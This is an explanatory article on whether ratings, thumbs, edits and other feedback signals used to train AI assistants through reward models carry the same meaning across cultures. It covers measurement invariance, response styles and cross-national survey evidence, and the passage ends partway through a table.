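# Do the behavioral signals used to infer human preferences mean the same thing across cultures?

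## How AI systems infer what people want from what they do

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn part of their behavior from evidence about what people like. Developers can't observe what people like directly, so their systems infer a person's *latent preference*, meaning what the person actually wants, from *signals*. A signal is an act such as rating an answer, clicking thumbs up or down, editing a draft or leaving the conversation. It is explicit if the person gives it in order to evaluate something, and implicit if it is a by-product of ordinary use. Some signals come from raters, whom a company or research team asks to judge answers, and others come from users, who react while doing something else.

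Inferring what people want from what they do requires a rule that links behavior to preference. Developers commonly apply one rule to everybody, but it may not hold everywhere. If people in two countries like an answer equally well but rate it differently out of habit, a system with a single rule will wrongly infer that their tastes differ. It can also treat a real difference in taste as noise.

### From judgments to a trained assistant

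The best-known method of learning from such signals is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, the developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, people judge many of its answers, and the developer uses these judgments to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict how much people will like an answer. Third, the language model writes several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

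RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, learning from preferences mainly shapes style and subtle qualities that people like but find hard to write down as rules. One might expect cultures to differ in these areas.

Raters can score a single answer, say from 1 to 5, or compare two answers and pick the better one. Comparisons are the common choice for training. Even where raters can mark one answer as "much better" or "slightly better", developers often reduce the judgment to a plain choice before fitting the reward model. The usual way of fitting it is the Bradley-Terry model:

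$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward scores of the two answers, and $e$ is the constant 2.718... The expression on the right is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

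Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. A rater's general harshness therefore doesn't affect their comparisons, though it does lower their ratings. The formula also has no term for the rater. If half the raters clearly prefer A and the other half clearly prefer B, the best fit gives A and B equal scores, as if the raters were indifferent, even though none of them were.

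*Reward-rational choice* is an attempt to treat many other kinds of behavior in the same way. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), these include correcting a robot's movement and switching the robot off. For each behavior, the researcher lists what the person could have done, links each option to an outcome, and assumes that people choose options with more rewarding outcomes more often, following the same exponential form as above. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the scheme to ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. The inferred preferences depend heavily on which options the researcher lists. For example, a user who would never think of complaining to a machine has not chosen silence over complaint, but a log of the conversation would look the same if they had.

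People using a working product usually react to one answer at a time rather than comparing two. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether an answer would receive a heart, and treated every answer without a heart as a negative example. This design does not cancel out differences in how readily groups tap a heart, so the predicted score reflects that readiness as well as how much they like the answer. Most of the positive examples also tend to come from people who tap often.

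### The signals and their assumptions

Users rarely give explicit signals, such as clicking a dislike button. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2026) searched about 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant for signs of dissatisfaction and found 65 clicks on the dislike button, compared with 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones. This gives developers a strong reason to use implicit signals too, but they have to make an assumption about each kind of behavior before they can treat it as evidence of a preference.

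| Signal | Assumption that turns it into evidence |
|---|---|
| Rating | A higher number means more liking, and the same number means the same liking whoever gives it. |
| Comparison | The answer a person picks is the one that person would rather have received. |
| Thumb or heart | A tap expresses approval or disapproval of the answer, and people who feel the same way are equally likely to tap. |
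| Edit | The person prefers the edited text to the original draft. |
| Rephrasing | The person asks again because the answer fell short. |
| Reaction to a refusal | Someone who objects thinks the refusal was wrong, and someone who accepts it thinks it was reasonable. |
| Continued use | People come back to an assistant because it serves them well. |
| Conversation length | People talk longer when they like the answers. |

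Developers often state these assumptions openly, but they do not all make the same ones. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), who worked on entertainment chatbots at Chai Research, assumed that captivated users talk for longer and are more likely to return. One of their labeling rules counted the chatbot's last few answers before a user left as failures and all earlier ones as successes. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI also treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, but says that less time in the product is "often" a sign that it worked. Developers can therefore treat a long conversation as a good sign for a chatbot built for companionship but a bad sign for an assistant built to help with tasks.

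Edits seem to be safer evidence of what people want because they take work, but they are still imperfect. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) ranks the edited text above the draft but notes that the user may have stopped well short of the ideal answer. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), on clinicians who correct AI-written medical notes, cautions against assuming that every edit shows what the note should contain.

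Follow-up messages are harder to interpret. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) points out that they can reveal different faults in an answer, such as being wrong, ignoring an instruction or missing the user's taste. Thanks are also ambiguous. *WildReward* (2026) classifies gratitude as clear satisfaction. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) excludes thanks for the effort rather than the result, along with silence and moving on without comment, because they give no clear verdict. This difference matters most where people say thanks as a routine courtesy.

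Han and colleagues found that users tend not to react positively to a refusal even when refusing was right, and their heart-based reward model learned to penalize valid refusals. The wording of a refusal also affects how users react. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

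The same signal can mean different things even without a difference in culture. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) compares two interfaces of one creative assistant, a gallery where users search for images and designs and a chat. Users reformulated 44.4% of the time in the chat and 33.1% in the gallery. In the gallery, a new query usually meant that the results were irrelevant, while in the chat it mostly meant that the user had seen a result and wanted a change, such as a bluer color or a bolder font. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the chat was the worse product. Lambert warns more generally that developers may take proxies such as viewing time or a repeated question from one setting without asking how the setting shaped them. Deliberate judgments are also made in a particular setting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference data as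 judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure.

### Three explanations of a group difference

Suppose raters in two countries score the same blunt answer for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score is 4 in country A and 2 in country B.

The raters may want different things. People in B may dislike bluntness and prefer an assistant that softens its advice. If so, the gap reflects a real difference in preferences, and an assistant that gives both countries the same blunt answer serves B badly.

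Or raters in B may like the answer just as much but reserve high marks for exceptional answers, so their 2 means the same as a 4 in A. Survey researchers call this habit a *response style*. For thumbs and hearts, the counterpart is a *reporting threshold*, which is how pleased or annoyed a person must be before tapping at all. If the two groups differ only in how they report, softening the answer for B is unnecessary.

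The raters may also understand the criterion differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF measures real preferences, gives the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. If A's raters judged whether the answer was informative and B's judged whether it was considerate, the 4 and the 2 are ratings of different qualities. Both groups might still choose to receive the blunt answer.

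The two scores alone don't show which explanation is right. Asking raters to score a gentler answer as well partly helps. Suppose raters in country A give the gentler answer a 3, so they prefer the blunt one. The invented figures below show how raters in country B might score the answers under each explanation.

| Explanation of the gap | B's score, blunt answer | B's score, gentle answer | Answer B's raters would rather receive |
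|---|---|---|---|
| B wants something different | 2 | 4 | Gentle |
| B wants the same and scores lower | 2 | 1 | Blunt |
| B reads "helpful" as "considerate" | 2 | 4 | Blunt |

The extra answer shows that B uses the scale more strictly, because B's scores keep A's order but are two points lower throughout. It does not show whether people want something different or read "helpful" differently, because both produce identical ratings here. To find out, researchers have to change the question, for instance by asking which answer people would rather get, or by interviewing them about what they took the word to mean. Asking the same people twice does not help because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every test of consistency.

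A developer would adapt the assistant to each group if the groups want different things, adjust the scores if they report their preferences differently, and rewrite the question if the criterion was unclear. More than one explanation can apply at once, with one point of the gap coming from taste and the other from reporting habits. The raw scores could be compared directly if people with the same latent preference gave the same signal, on average, whatever group they belonged to. Psychologists who study measurement call this condition *measurement invariance*.

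All of this assumes that people have a preference to report, which is sometimes doubtful. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people from many countries, and found 44 cases in which one person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a bare greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as reflecting no real opinion. They selected these cases for inconsistency, so the share does not apply to ratings in general, but this kind of noise could account for a fair amount of a gap between two small groups of raters.

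### What stands in for culture

Datasets rarely record culture itself, so researchers use proxies. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) screened 1,062 candidate records of research on safety ratings. Only eight datasets included both the raters' demographics and some geographic attribute, and none recorded which culture the raters felt they belonged to.

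Country of residence is easy to collect, but it groups recent arrivals with lifelong residents. Country of birth avoids this but groups people who emigrated as children with people who stayed. Nationality can mislead in paid online work, where people with two passports may report the one that brings higher wages. For these reasons, Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of longest residence or country of birth to country of current residence, and country of birth to nationality.

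Language is often the only clue to a user's culture in an assistant's logs. Grouping users by language puts people in Madrid and Mexico City together, and it misplaces the many people who write in English as a second language. When raters answer in different languages, the translation of the question can also produce differences in their answers that are unrelated to their preferences.

*Cultural zones* are a coarser proxy that groups countries by their values. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. Together the axes account for over 70% of the variation between countries in the survey's answers. The zones follow shared values and history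 more than geography, so the Latin American zone includes the Philippines. Some studies use only the map's four quadrants, which can put Confucian and Orthodox European countries in the same group. The survey does not cover every country, and its data for some countries are old.

This map shows each country as a single point, which hides differences between its regions, classes, religions and generations, and between individuals. When Saakyan and colleagues added cultural zones to statistical models of safety ratings, the unexplained variation between raters fell by about 5% on average across the eight datasets, ranging from 0.4% to 18.4%. The remaining variation is between countries in the same zone and between people in the same country. Earlier studies they cite found that a rater's own moral values predict safety judgments better than broad demographic groups do, but few projects can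 afford to survey every rater's values.

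## When a signal can be compared between groups

Measurement invariance has an exact definition, which starts from a simple model of how a latent preference becomes a signal:

$$s = \tau_g + \lambda_g\,\theta + \varepsilon$$

For a rating, $s$ is the number a person gives and $\theta$ (theta) is how much that person likes the answer. The subscript $g$ marks values specific to the person's group. The *intercept* $\tau_g$ is the group's average rating when $\theta = 0$, a fixed reference level of liking. The *loading* $\lambda_g$ is how many points the rating rises when liking rises by one unit. The error $\varepsilon$ covers everything else, such as a careless click, and averages to zero.

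A group that rates strictly has a low intercept. A group that avoids both ends of the scale has a low loading, because its members rate an answer only slightly higher when they like it much more. If every group has the same intercept and loading, a difference between two groups' average ratings can only come from a difference in liking.

### Three levels of invariance

Researchers can't estimate a group's intercept or loading from a single rating, because they don't observe $\theta$, so they ask several questions about the same thing. A survey of assistant users might ask whether an answer was helpful, was clear and solved the problem, and whether the person would use the assistant again. If satisfaction drives all four replies, they rise and fall together, and the correlations among them show how strongly each one depends on satisfaction. Each question has its own intercept and loading in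 each group. Invariance has three levels, each including the one before it.

| Level | What the groups share | What a researcher may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions reflect the same latent quality. | No numbers between groups, only results within each group. |
| Metric | The loadings are also equal. | Gaps and relationships, such as "X prefers A to B by more than Y does". |
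| Scalar | The intercepts are also equal. | Averages, such as "X is more satisfied than Y". |

Suppose raters in country X give two answers average scores of 4 and 3, and raters in country Y give them 3 and 2. If the loadings are equal but the intercepts may differ, we can't tell from the averages which country's raters like the answers more, but the one-point gap between the answers reflects the same difference in liking in both countries. If Y's loading is half of X's, Y's one-point gap reflects twice as large a difference in liking.

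*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of values in the European Social Survey, treats metric invariance as enough for comparing covariances and regression coefficients between groups. One such coefficient would be how strongly satisfaction depends on the length of an answer.

The usual test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which fits the model several times. The first version assumes only that the same questions belong together in every group, and leaves the loadings and intercepts free to differ. The second version forces the loadings to be equal across groups, and the third forces the intercepts to be equal as well. Each restriction makes the model fit slightly worse, and the researcher decides whether the fit has worsened too much to accept the restriction.

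Standard significance tests are little help with that decision because they flag even trivial losses of fit in a large sample, so researchers look at changes in fit indices instead. *AI adoption and student success among EFL learners*, a survey of language students, follows a common rule. A restricted model passes if the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by no more than 0.010 and RMSEA, an index of misfit, rises by no more than 0.015. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a dental questionnaire, applies the same limits but notes that researchers have not agreed on the best indices or cut-offs.

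Factor analysis also cannot detect a response habit that affects all the questions alike, only one that affects some more than others. Suppose all the loadings equal one, and people in one country add half a point to every reply out of politeness. Their replies look exactly as they would if everyone there were half a point more satisfied, so the data pass the test for scalar invariance, and the researcher wrongly concludes that people there really are more satisfied.

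Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single question. To find it, researchers match people from two groups who score the same on the other questions, then compare their answers to the question being tested. If people from the two groups with equal overall satisfaction systematically differ on "Was the answer clear?", that question works differently in the two groups. *The latent structure of depressive symptoms* treats a failure of scalar invariance as a sign of DIF, so tests for scalar invariance and tests for DIF detect much the same problem.

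DIF can be common after translation. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looked for it in two benchmarks taken by AI models. In MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the tested items showed significant DIF relative to English across ten languages. In MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the average was 31.8% across six languages, with a high of 69% in Swahili. Across both benchmarks, the average shift was about 22 percentage points for an item that a model had an even chance of solving. Because the models were answering questions with correct answers, these figures don't show how often human ratings shift, but they suggest that a translated rating question needs its own check.

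Researchers can apply the same idea to raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes tests of whether a rater is unexpectedly harsh or lenient toward particular groups or conditions. All these methods need more data than most preference datasets contain. Ghafouri and colleagues call for information about the annotators and several items for each quality, so that researchers can detect when people read a criterion differently. If a dataset has only one choice per pair of answers, researchers have no second question to compare that choice with and can't estimate loadings.

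### How pooling can reverse a ranking

Unequal intercepts distort comparisons most when the groups rate different things. Suppose two AI models, A and B, have true scores of 3.5 and 3.7. People in country X rate everything 0.5 too high, and people in country Y rate everything 0.5 too low. Model A gets 80% of its ratings from X and model B gets 20%, with the rest coming from Y. Model A then averages 3.8 and model B averages 3.4, so the worse model ranks higher.

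| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Average rating in X | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Average rating in Y | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Share of ratings from X | 80% | 20% |
| Pooled average | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Model B wins in both countries but loses by 0.4 when the ratings are pooled. The pooled gap is the true gap plus a distortion:

$$\text{pooled gap} = (3.5-3.7) + (0.8-0.2)\times(0.5-(-0.5)) = -0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4$$

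The distortion equals the difference between the two models' shares of ratings from X times the difference between the countries' intercepts. In this example, the models would tie if 60% of A's ratings and 40% of B's came from X. Any larger imbalance would reverse the ranking. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

If both models had the same mix of raters, the distortion would disappear, even though the ratings would still be biased. A developer who knows where each rating came from can also compare the models within each country and then average the two differences. Neither remedy requires knowing which country's ratings are closer to the truth.

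### How a reporting threshold changes the training data

Suppose satisfaction follows the same normal distribution in two groups of equal size, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People in the first group tap thumbs up when their satisfaction exceeds 1, and those in the second only when it exceeds 2. The first group taps on 15.9% of answers and the second on 2.3%, so the first supplies about seven times as many positive examples even though the two groups are equally satisfied.

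A tap and its absence also mean different things in the two groups. Average satisfaction with answers that got a tap is about 1.5 in the first group and 2.4 in the second. For answers without a tap, it is about −0.29 in the first group and −0.06 in the second, which is almost the same as the average for all answers. A model that treats every answer without a tap as a failure, as Han and colleagues' heart-based model did, would therefore learn very little about what the second group dislikes.

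Looking only at changes within each group doesn't fully solve the problem. If an update raises everyone's satisfaction by half a standard deviation, the first group's tapping rate rises by 15 percentage points, to 30.9%, and the second group's by only 4.4 points, to 6.7%. A developer who compared these increases might conclude that the update mainly helped the first group.

Suppose a new style of answer raises satisfaction by 0.5 in the first group but lowers it by 2 in the second. The overall tapping rate still rises, from 9.1% to 15.4%, because the first group taps much more and the second group's rate was already too low to fall much. A developer optimizing for taps would therefore adopt the style, even though it makes people less satisfied on average.

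The thumbs alone cannot show that the thresholds differ, because the same rates of 15.9% and 2.3% would appear if both groups had a threshold of 1 and the second group were one standard deviation less satisfied.

### What comparisons repair

When one person judges both answers, the intercept cancels:

$$s_A-s_B = \lambda_g(\theta_A-\theta_B)+(\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B)$$

In the ranking example, raters who see both models prefer B by 0.2 on average in each country, so the mix of countries no longer reverses the order. This is a strong reason to collect comparisons rather than ratings. However, a comparison cancels a group's intercept only if the intercept is the same for both answers, and it does not remove the loading.

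When people choose between two answers, the loading determines how reliably they pick the one they like better. If they like A more by one unit, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance that they pick A with a loading of 2, but only 62% with a loading of 0.5. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each annotator a parameter of this kind and interprets it as commitment to the task, where zero means random choices. But low values could equally come from an unfamiliar language or a confusing question. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) adds an offset and a slope for each annotator, which correspond to the intercept and the loading.

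A standard reward model has neither. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the quantity it is fitted to as the *pooled win probability*, the average over annotators of each one's probability of preferring one answer to another:

$$\bar p(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i(A\succ B)$$

Suppose half the raters have a loading of 2 and like A more than B by one unit, while the other half have a loading of 0.5 and like B more than A by one unit. The raters like A and B equally on average, but the pooled win probability for A is 63%, the average of 88% in the first group and 38% in the second, so the reward model gives A a higher score. For a tie, the second group would have to like B more by four units, because its loading is a quarter of the first group's.

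Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the problem arises even if everyone has the same loading. They imagine two equally common types of user and three possible answers. The first type values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average value (5), but a standard method ranks the first answer (4.5) above it. Halving everyone's loading reverses the order of these two, although nobody's preferences have changed.

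The cause is the curve that turns differences in liking into probabilities. It flattens near 0% and 100%, so a very strong preference counts for little more than a fairly strong one. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two types of user, anonymous comparisons can't in general reveal which answer has the highest average value, however many comparisons are collected. Knowing that the same person made two of the choices helps, because researchers can then estimate how much people differ. In an experiment with three types of simulated user who wanted answers of different lengths, a reward model trained on ordinary anonymous choices agreed with the true average in 89.6% of test cases. Agreement rose to 93.9% when the model was trained only on choices that all three types shared.

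Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person implied by the pooled scores a "mythical user" and calculate how badly that user can represent real ones. Their measure, *distortion*, divides the best achievable average utility by the average utility that the method delivers in the worst case. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can keep distortion below

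$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the loading and each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. With $\beta=5$, the bound is about 2.5, so in the worst case every method delivers at most around 40% of the achievable average. This is a limit for unfavorable populations, and typical losses could be much smaller. It also assumes that everyone reports in the same way. Different loadings add a further problem, because the choices of a group with a loading of 2 and a gap of 1 look exactly like those of a group with a loading of 1 and a gap of 2. Choices alone cannot show whether a group cares more or just chooses more consistently.

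Comparisons also don't remove a bias that favors one kind of answer. Suppose people in one group like a blunt answer and a courteous answer equally, but a social norm leads them to endorse the courteous one. In the model, their intercept is higher for the courteous answer, so subtracting one signal from the other leaves the norm's effect in the result. If people in another group chose the courteous answer just as often because they preferred it, the two sets of comparisons would be identical.

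People's beliefs about a system can also lead them to choose differently even when they want the same thing. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who trusts the car's driving may choose the short road, while someone who wants the same outcome but doubts the car may choose the long one. In a human study, changing what people believed the system could do changed their choices. Groups that differ in how much they trust AI could therefore make different comparisons even if they want the same things.

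### Why behavior alone cannot settle it

The courtesy example is a case of a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper models a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into behavior and includes every bias, habit and mistake. Both are unknown to an observer, who sees only the resulting behavior, $\pi=p(R)$.

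It can be proved that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner (a rule for turning wants into choices) would produce that behavior from that reward function. The proof simply defines a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the person wants. Someone who always picks the courteous answer might want courtesy and choose well, have no preference and follow a fixed rule, or dislike courtesy and always choose the opposite of what they want. All three accounts predict the same choices. More data of the same kind can't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the person's behavior perfectly.

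Preferring the simplest account does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Reversing both the person's wants and the way they act on them adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a preference from its opposite. The fixed-rule account is also among the simplest. The researchers argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of human wants and biases is more complex than these artificial ones.

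Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behavior, which observation alone can't supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, but the assumptions may differ across cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviors in systematically different ways. A developer who decides that one group "really" prefers courtesy and another is only being polite may be applying their own culture's assumptions.

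This result doesn't make every explanation equally plausible, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect that a few modest assumptions could let a system infer the rest. For example, a researcher could check whether people still choose courteous answers when nobody will see their choice, but this is informative only if private choices are closer to what people want. That assumption is debatable, since someone who values a norm of courtesy may want an assistant to follow it too.

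### The dispute over whether invariance is necessary

Survey researchers disagree about how much a failed invariance test matters. Much of the argument concerns the World Values Survey. *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (Rudnev, 2016) describes an early exchange in which Alemán and Woods tested whether the survey's index of self-expression values, the values behind the cultural zones, was invariant across countries. Welzel and Inglehart answered that such tests count meaningful variation as a fault. Rudnev had tried a similar test, but found so much non-invariance that his models failed to reach a solution.

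Welzel mainly objects that the tests focus on whether the questions in an index correlate with one another in the same way everywhere. In a response that Rudnev published (*Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, 2016), Welzel argues that this leads researchers to reject indices with strong "external linkages", meaning that they correlate as expected with other things. For instance, if countries' scores on self-expression values track how democratic they are, he would consider that better evidence for the index than matching loadings.

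Welzel and colleagues argued in *Non-Invariance?* (2021) that much non-invariance arises arithmetically, because most surveys use scales with fixed ends. When nearly everyone in a country gives the highest answer, little variation remains, and the correlations between questions have to shrink. If half of a country says yes to one yes-or-no question and 98% says yes to another, the correlation between them cannot exceed 0.14, however closely people connect the two ideas. A factor analysis may then find unequal loadings even if people everywhere understand the questions in the same way. The researchers conclude that non-invariance is weak evidence of a difference in meaning and doesn't affect an index's links to other variables.

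Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reject this conclusion in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They point out that some forms of factor analysis are designed for ordered categories. These treat a reply as crossing a threshold on an underlying continuous scale, as in the thumbs example, so they do not require high correlations between raw replies near the end of a scale.

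Meuleman and colleagues also object to treating a value index as *formative*. In a formative index, the parts make up the quality being measured, as income and education might make up social status, so they need not correlate. In a *reflective* measure, the latent quality causes people's answers. Meuleman and colleagues argue that Welzel and colleagues give too little reason for the formative view and ignore the difficulty of validating such an index.

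Third, they object to using external linkages as a substitute for invariance, because a correlation across countries is itself a comparison between them. Suppose people in rich countries give higher ratings out of habit, and rich countries also tend to be more democratic. The index would correlate with democracy even if it measured only the habit. *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias* (2022) supports this objection with simulations, research on response styles and data from the World Values Survey's own index of support for choice. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and his colleagues replied to both critiques and maintained that the usual tests cannot distinguish differences in meaning from effects of the arithmetic of fixed scales.

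In *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025), Kusano, Napier and Jost take a position closer to Welzel's. They argue that invariance standards arose from concern about fairness in high-stakes selection of individuals and are rarely appropriate for comparing cultures. A conference talk with the same title argues that a cultural measure need not be invariant if it proves valid at the group level.

The dispute affects how far researchers can rely on cultural zones. A country's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map may partly reflect how its people answer surveys, so the distance between two countries is not a reliable measure of how much their values differ. Zones are safer as rough labels for grouping raters. People in countries with similar survey answers may also use rating scales in similar ways, but this could make it harder to tell whether a difference between zones comes from values or response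 style.

The case for requiring invariance is stronger for pooled reward models than for research on national values. A rating or a tap is reflective, meaning that the person's liking is supposed to cause it, so the formative defense does not apply. External linkages, which correlate national averages with other facts about countries, are not enough either, because a reward model puts individual signals on one scale and these are used to determine which answers to reinforce. A group can therefore lose influence merely because of how it reports its preferences. This makes the use of reward models closer to the selection of individuals, where Kusano and colleagues locate the original reason for invariance.

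Welzel's arithmetic is a reason not to read every failed test as a cultural difference in meaning. If most ratings in one country are at 5, loadings may be unequal because raters there can't go any higher. But the problem harms the reward model whatever its cause. Raters who have given a good answer the top mark cannot show that they like another one better, so their preferences among good answers count for less than those of raters who left room above their ratings.

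## How people in different countries use rating scales

Most of the evidence on how people use rating scales comes from surveys, and most of the rest comes from online reviews. Survey researchers describe four main response styles and measure each by counting answers. The table shows how they count them on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

| Response style | Habit | Measure |
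|---|---|---|
| Acquiescent | Agreeing whatever the statement | Share of answers that are 4 or 5 |
| Disacquiescent | Disagreeing whatever the statement | Share of answers that are 1 or 2 |
| Extreme | Choosing the ends of the scale | Share of answers that are 1 or 5 |
| Middle | Choosing the midpoint | Share of answers that are 3 |

In the measurement model, acquiescence raises a group's intercept, and an extreme response style raises its loading. An extreme response style also raises average ratings if most people's opinions are favorable.

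If a survey asks only about things that people in one country value highly, a large share of 4s and 5s may reflect their actual opinions rather than a habit of choosing high ratings. These counts are more convincing evidence of a habit when the questions cover many unrelated subjects.

### Country patterns in surveys

In 2006, the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing published a mail survey that compared response styles in 26 countries. She summarizes the results in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2022).

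| Countries | Response styles |
|---|---|
| Northern and Western Europe | Less agreement, more disagreement |
| Southern Europe and most of Latin America | More agreement, less disagreement |
| Russia and Poland | Much disagreement, few midpoints, few answers at the positive end |
| Bulgaria and Lithuania | The reverse of Russia and Poland |
| China and Hong Kong | Medium agreement, little disagreement, few extremes, many midpoints |
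| Malaysia and India | The reverse of China and Hong Kong on nearly every measure |
| Japan | The least agreement, the most disagreement and the most midpoints of all 26 countries |

Japan, China and Malaysia therefore have quite different patterns, so "Asian response style" is not a useful category. National averages can also hide differences within a country. The response styles of Malaysian-born Chinese respondents generally fell between those of Malays and those of people in mainland China and Hong Kong, so a single correction for Malaysia would fit neither Malaysian group well.

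Harzing also found that acquiescence and answers at the positive end of the scale were more common in countries with higher levels of collectivism, extraversion, acceptance of unequal power and discomfort with uncertainty.

Some studies suggest that people in a given country do not have one fixed way of using rating scales. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that differences between countries changed with the question format. Harzing describes a related experiment in which Chinese, Australian and German respondents used a ten-point scale. They gave extreme answers more often when the ends of the scale were opposites ("typically Australian" and "typically Chinese") than when the ends were degrees of one quality ("low" and "high" performance). Respondents who had studied cross-national differences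 also gave more extreme answers to the questions about typical behavior, probably because they were more confident.

Researchers also disagree about whether response style is an error. *Response styles and personality traits* (2014) found that national response styles were systematically related to national scores on a personality questionnaire. It concludes that cultures may teach people to amplify or moderate what they express. If so, removing response style from the data would also remove some real information about the culture. Even so, reading a moderate rating as a weak preference would be a mistake if the rater had learned to express strong preferences moderately.

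### Seven points, rankings and English

*Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a better question format could reduce these problems. The study used two samples from the same 16 countries. Between 2001 and 2003, 1,965 undergraduates rated the importance of 18 features of an ideal job, such as high earnings or friendly colleagues, on a five-point scale. In 2005 and 2006, 1,714 MBA students rated 29 such features on a seven-point scale.

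When the scale had seven points instead of five, the share of middle answers fell from 21.2% to 13.2%, and the share of extreme answers fell from 28.2% to 23.2%. Part of this is due to the added options. The midpoint became one of seven options rather than one of five, so random answering would also have produced fewer middle answers. It would have cut the share of extreme answers by 29%, more than the actual drop of 18%.

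Differences between countries shrank on the longer scale, as measured by the F-statistic, which compares variation between countries with variation within them. It fell from 6.8 to 2.1 for middle answers and from 11.0 to 6.3 for extreme answers. It fell proportionally less for agreement, from 15.4 to 11.1, and for disagreement, from 21.4 to 14.0. A longer scale gives people more room for moderate answers, but it does little to reduce a general readiness to agree. The samples also differed in age and work experience, so the longer scale may not explain the whole improvement.

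The MBA students also ranked solutions to management problems. In one scenario, a superior describes a product incorrectly in front of clients, and respondents pick the best three of seven possible reactions, which range from politely correcting the superior to doing nothing. Respondents can't agree with every option or place them all in the middle, so the ranking format prevents all four response styles.

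To see whether rankings or ratings gave more believable results, Harzing and colleagues grouped countries by the similarity of their answers. They compared these groups with those of GLOBE, a large earlier study of national cultures. The groups based on rankings matched GLOBE's much better. On a scale from 0 (most alike) to 1 (least alike), the distance between the United States and Britain was 0.10 in the rankings and 0.34 in the ratings. The distance between the United States and Malaysia was 0.52 in the rankings but only 0.04 in the ratings. The researchers think that the groups based on ratings reflected response style more than culture. American respondents, for instance, agree with statements about as readily as Southern Europeans do.

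This is good evidence for ranking, but the ratings concerned jobs and the rankings concerned management, so the change of subject may explain some of the difference in results. The American sample came from El Paso, on the Mexican border, and may not represent the United States well. Ranking also doesn't show how strongly people like or dislike the options, because a person who likes all seven can give the same ranking as a person who dislikes them all.

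The same project tested the effect of language. In each country, the researchers either assigned English and native-language questionnaires at random or gave the two versions to comparable classes. Countries differed less when people answered in English.

| Format | Difference between countries, native language | Difference between countries, English | Reduction | Questions with a significant reduction |
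|---|---|---|---|---|
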